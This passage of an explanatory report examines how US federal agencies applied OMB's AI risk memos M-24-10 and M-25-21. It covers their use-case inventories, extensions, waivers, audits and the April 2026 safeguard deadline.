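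Under the minimum practices, the agency would have had to check whether Insight performed worse for some groups of claimants, and train staff not to trust its alerts too readily. It could have used its existing appeals process to meet the human review requirement. The National Academy of Social Insurance, citing the agency's compliance plan, reports that the agency's own rules also required an impact assessment and a risk matrix for every AI use, but a bias report only for rights-impacting ones.

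If the agency could not finish testing for bias by December 1, it could have asked OMB for an extension. If letting claimants opt out would have caused undue hardship, its Chief AI Officer could have waived that practice. Without an extension or waiver, if Insight did not meet the required practices, the agency would have had to stop using it.

In the December 2024 inventory, the agency classified nine of its 23 AI uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Only three of the 41 agencies in OMB's summary reported a higher share, so the agency was willing to use the label. The summary does not name the nine uses, so it does not show how the agency classified Insight.

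The second example, Behavidence, is a mental health app that appeared in an earlier Veterans Affairs inventory. It runs in the background on a veteran's phone and records how often and how long they use other apps. According to a 2021 department news release that Tobin-Miyaji cites, the app compares this data with data from people who have conditions such as depression and anxiety, and could help diagnose the user. M-24-10 presumes that AI for diagnosing patients or detecting mental health problems affects both rights and safety. The presumption would cover Behavidence if the department used it in veterans' care, though a purely experimental use might fall under the memo's exclusion for research.

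Tobin-Miyaji concluded that the department either did not realize the app was rights-impacting or was deliberately hiding information. A simpler explanation is that she was reading an inventory from before agencies had to classify their uses. The department classified its uses in December 2024 and put 145 of 227 in the protected categories, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). That was the most of any agency in OMB's summary, but it is unclear from the total whether Behavidence was among them.

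## What happened at the deadline and after

The minimum practices became binding on December 1, 2024, and agencies had to submit their inventories of AI uses to OMB about two weeks later. The first consolidated list covered 37 agencies and 1,757 uses, up from 710 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). Agencies had classified 227 of these uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, including 145 at Veterans Affairs.

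According to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), OMB had also given agencies up to a year of extra time for 206 uses, after considering why the agency could not meet the deadline, how it would reach compliance and limit the risks in the meantime, and whether taking the AI offline would interrupt critical government processes. The last consideration is understandable, but it meant that the more an agency depended on a system, the stronger its case for running it without full safeguards.

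Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for mitigating emerging risks and for impact assessments.

### Counting the extensions

A later version of the list shows that the 206 extensions can't mean that nine in ten of the 227 classified uses missed the deadline. By January 23, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget had inventories from 41 agencies, with 2,133 uses, 351 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Four agencies that were absent in December (Education, Justice, Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration) account for exactly the 376 additional uses, and Justice alone for all 124 additional rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses. The other agencies' figures therefore seem unchanged between the two dates.

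Homeland Security had 34 protected uses on the December list, but only five had extensions. Excluding the other 29, at most 198 of the original 227 uses could have had extensions, so at least eight of the 206 extended uses must have been missing from the list. They were probably at Justice, which could have obtained extensions in the fall but had not yet filed its inventory.

Dividing 206 by 351 gives 59 percent, which is also unreliable because the 351 include uses still in development, which did not need an extension. The 206 may include uses that agencies kept off the public list. The right denominator is the number of protected uses in operation on December 1, which OMB's summaries do not include.

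The January list shows roughly which agencies had the extensions. Agencies other than Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security had only 48 protected uses in total. If every extended use was on the list, Veterans Affairs and Justice together must have had at least 153 of the 206 extensions.

Most agencies had few or no AI uses that could need an extension. Twenty-five of the 41 reported no rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, including Interior, which listed 180 uses in total, and Transportation, which listed 66. HHS had the longest list, at 271 uses, and put four in those categories. Many of its uses may have been internal office tools, but four is a low number for a department that runs health programs.

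### Assessments completed and safeguards missing

A month after the inventories were due, Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, gave a more reassuring account in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025). She wrote that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. She put such uses at about 13 percent of the inventory, which matches 227 of 1,757, so her completion rates probably refer to those 227 uses.

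In that case, fewer than 46 uses lacked an impact assessment and fewer than 69 lacked an independent evaluation, so at most 113 lacked one or both. This is far below 206, although agencies had cited these two practices among their most common reasons for needing more time.

The figures can still be reconciled. An extension applied to a whole use, even if only one practice was missing, and OMB's inventory form asked about extensions separately from the practices. A use could therefore have a finished impact assessment and an extension for another practice. Agencies also had to request extensions by mid-October, and some probably finished their assessments in the two months before they filed their inventories. Some of the extended uses were also not among the 227.

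Martorana also reported that nearly half of rights-impacting uses had a way to contest the AI's output or opt out of it. The rest did not necessarily violate M-24-10, which required both only where practicable, but these are the safeguards that a person refused a benefit would notice first. She described the extensions as granted "in select cases", although there were 206 of them.

### Homeland Security's decisions

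The fullest account of how one agency met the deadline comes from Eric Hysen, then Homeland Security's Chief AI Officer. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, counted 39 protected uses, five more than OMB's table. Ten were not yet deployed. Of the 29 in operation, 24 met the minimum practices and five had extensions until December 1, 2025:

- a translation app for informal conversations between border officers and travelers
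- two tools, Babel and Fivecast ONYX, that search social media and other public sources for information on people already under investigation
- a scanner that looks for concealed objects on pedestrians at border facilities
- a tool that picks out faces in video evidence so that investigators can compare them with government databases

The department needed the extra time to get information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. Agencies that buy software can't assess data the vendor hasn't shown them.

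During the review, Hysen's team also found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had not tested its Hurricane Score enough for bias. The agency uses the score to estimate whether a noncitizen released under electronic monitoring will stop complying with the program. The team then compared the score's predictions with who had actually absconded, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. Outsiders can't check this result because the department did the work itself and Hysen gave no figures, but the department might not have run the test without the deadline.

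Hysen also exempted 27 uses that M-24-10 presumed to affect rights or safety. One was a network of surveillance towers along the border, whose AI distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. He reasoned that border agents review every alert, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for their actions. He still told Customs and Border Protection to apply the minimum practices to the towers by February 2025 because of public interest in them.

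This reasoning is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the Hurricane Score. Hysen classified that score as rights-impacting, even though officers review it too and he described it as one of many factors in their decisions. His caution about the score seems like good policy to me, but it shows how much depended on one official's reading of "principal basis".

Hysen issued no waivers. OMB's summaries give no total for waivers, and neither they nor FedScoop's later reviews identify any granted under M-24-10, though individual inventory entries could contain some. Agencies had little reason to use waivers while OMB was granting extensions freely.

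### What the auditors tested

In December 2023, before OMB issued M-24-10, GAO reported that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every AI use in their inventories. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed uses that turned out not to be AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, agencies had implemented four of them.

Two later GAO reports covered the period after the deadline, but neither tested the safeguards. In July 2025, GAO found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. GAO checked the inventories for problems such as duplicate and missing entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview. In September, it listed 94 government-wide AI requirements but did not assess whether agencies met them. OMB declined to meet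 with the auditors for that report.

Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit on January 30, 2025, six weeks after Hysen's account. The audit assessed how far the department had developed and implemented AI policies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the inspector general credited the department with appointing a Chief AI Officer and issuing guidance, but listed 20 areas for improvement. The department had no formal plan for carrying out its AI strategy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. These findings concern governance and don't establish whether the 24 uses that Hysen declared compliant actually were.

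The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had closer scrutiny, mostly of its AI inventory. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) asked the IRS for a list of its AI projects in 2023, received 33, and concluded that 16 of them were not AI. Six months later the IRS supplied a list of 68. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) says that the auditors could not independently identify the agency's AI projects, which they attributed to the newness of the technology and the lack of government-wide guidance. Their fieldwork was ending in June 2024, so they could not test compliance with a December deadline.

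Some of the same problems persisted. In March 2026, GAO reported that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory as of June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency, and the inventory omitted several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. Treasury's public inventory included 49 IRS uses in December 2024, while the internal list had 107. The rules allowed agencies to withhold sensitive uses and some research, so the gap is not itself a violation.

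None of these audits checked a sample of protected uses against the minimum practices, so almost all the evidence that agencies followed those practices comes from the agencies themselves.

### M-25-21 replaces the memorandum

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered OMB to revise M-24-10 within 60 days. Just Security pointed out at the time that the memorandum remained in force, but the IRS did not wait for its replacement. The IRS had adopted a policy in May 2024 that included the minimum practices. On March 11, 2025, *Interim Policy for AI Governance* (Rashidi, 2025) suspended that policy and removed its sections on classifying uses and applying safeguards.

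Until new guidance arrived, IRS units could deploy AI with approval from their own officials. Rashidi warned that later rules might apply to those systems retroactively. Dropping the policy may have had little immediate effect, since all of Treasury had reported only two protected uses, but it shows how quickly an agency could abandon a policy based on the memorandum.

OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), on April 3, 2025. In it, OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" but kept much of M-24-10's structure. Agencies still needed a Chief AI Officer, an annual inventory and a compliance plan every two years until 2036, and the large ones still needed a governance board. The test for waivers also stayed the same. The main changes concerned which uses needed safeguards and what those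 safeguards were.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected category | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Presumed uses | 28 groups, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | 15 groups, covering AI that is a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Who can exempt a presumed use | The Chief AI Officer | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
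| Independent check | Evaluation of the AI by an office that did not develop it | Review of the impact assessment by someone who did not develop the AI |
| Public involvement | Consultation with affected communities | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of adverse decisions; opt-out | Both required, with exceptions | Neither among the minimum practices |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
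| Extra time | Up to one year from OMB | No provision |
| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The new wording on presumed uses matters more than the shorter list. The presumption now applies only if a tool is a principal basis for the decision. Whether it is one is the hardest question, and an agency can settle it without having to justify an exemption.

Vought also dropped the separate requirement to check whether an AI performs worse for some demographic groups. Agencies must still monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law, and their impact assessments must address potential effects on civil rights. Agencies can still run the same tests, but a careless one could more easily skip them.

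M-25-21 did not mention the 206 extensions. The longest would have expired on December 1, 2025, but M-24-10, which set that date, no longer applied, and agencies now had until April 2026 to document the new practices. In effect, every extended use got at least four more months. OMB no longer had to determine by any set date how many of the 206 uses had complied.

### The 2025 plans

The second round of compliance plans was due on September 30, 2025, a day before a government shutdown began. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans, close to the 22 FedScoop had found a day after the 2024 deadline. But nine of the large agencies had posted neither a plan nor the AI strategy that M-25-21 newly required of them, whereas only five had missed the 2024 deadline for plans. Justice and NASA mentioned the shutdown when FedScoop asked.

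A year later, the plans had changed only slightly. Energy repeated its complaints about data and security authorizations in almost the same words, and GSA and Veterans Affairs also reused parts of their earlier text. Agencies may well have still faced the same obstacles, but the copied wording makes it hard to tell whether anyone had reassessed them.

Some agencies had turned earlier promises into procedures. Homeland Security had written the risk management framework it promised in 2024. Labor had a new form for documenting how a use of AI met the safeguards, and Energy had set up a working group that wrote a checklist for identifying high-impact AI. Transportation, which had identified no barriers in 2024, now listed limited access to computing tools, poorly prepared data and slow security reviews.

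All but three of the plans discussed waivers, though no agency reported approving one. Four agencies (Labor, Veterans Affairs, the Export-Import Bank and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC) confirmed they had found no use that needed a waiver. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still planning to develop a waiver process.

### The 2025 inventory

The shutdown delayed agencies' 2025 inventories until January 28, 2026. OMB's consolidated version lists about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects. Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact (Government Executive, 2026), up from 351 protected uses in the 2024 list. Their share of the total fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent,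 partly because of NASA's research entries.

The new inventory also lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who analyzed the data, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. But her test would also cover many minor tools, such as software that only sorts an officer's documents.

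Friedler also noticed that Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards than it had in 2024. The department may have kept the same safeguards without describing them, but readers could no longer tell.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had to document the new safeguards by April 3, 2026, or stop using the AI. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories.

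| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported every safeguard in place for its one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
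| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| GSA | Had not ended any use for non-compliance; published an inventory without risk levels |
| Commerce, HHS, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

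The best evidence that the deadline had some effect comes from Veterans Affairs, which took four systems out of full use. Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency relabeled systems, which removed the need for safeguards. The new labels may have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision or action, but an agency facing a deadline has an obvious incentive to conclude that safeguards are not required.

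The missing updates are more worrying because the five departments in the last row had reported 162 of the 351 protected uses in the 2024 list, almost all of them at Justice and Homeland Security. Homeland Security's newer high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and check the face against a database. The department had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West, also of Brookings, said this was no excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

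FedScoop also found one waiver, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. It waives the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned from earlier work. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.
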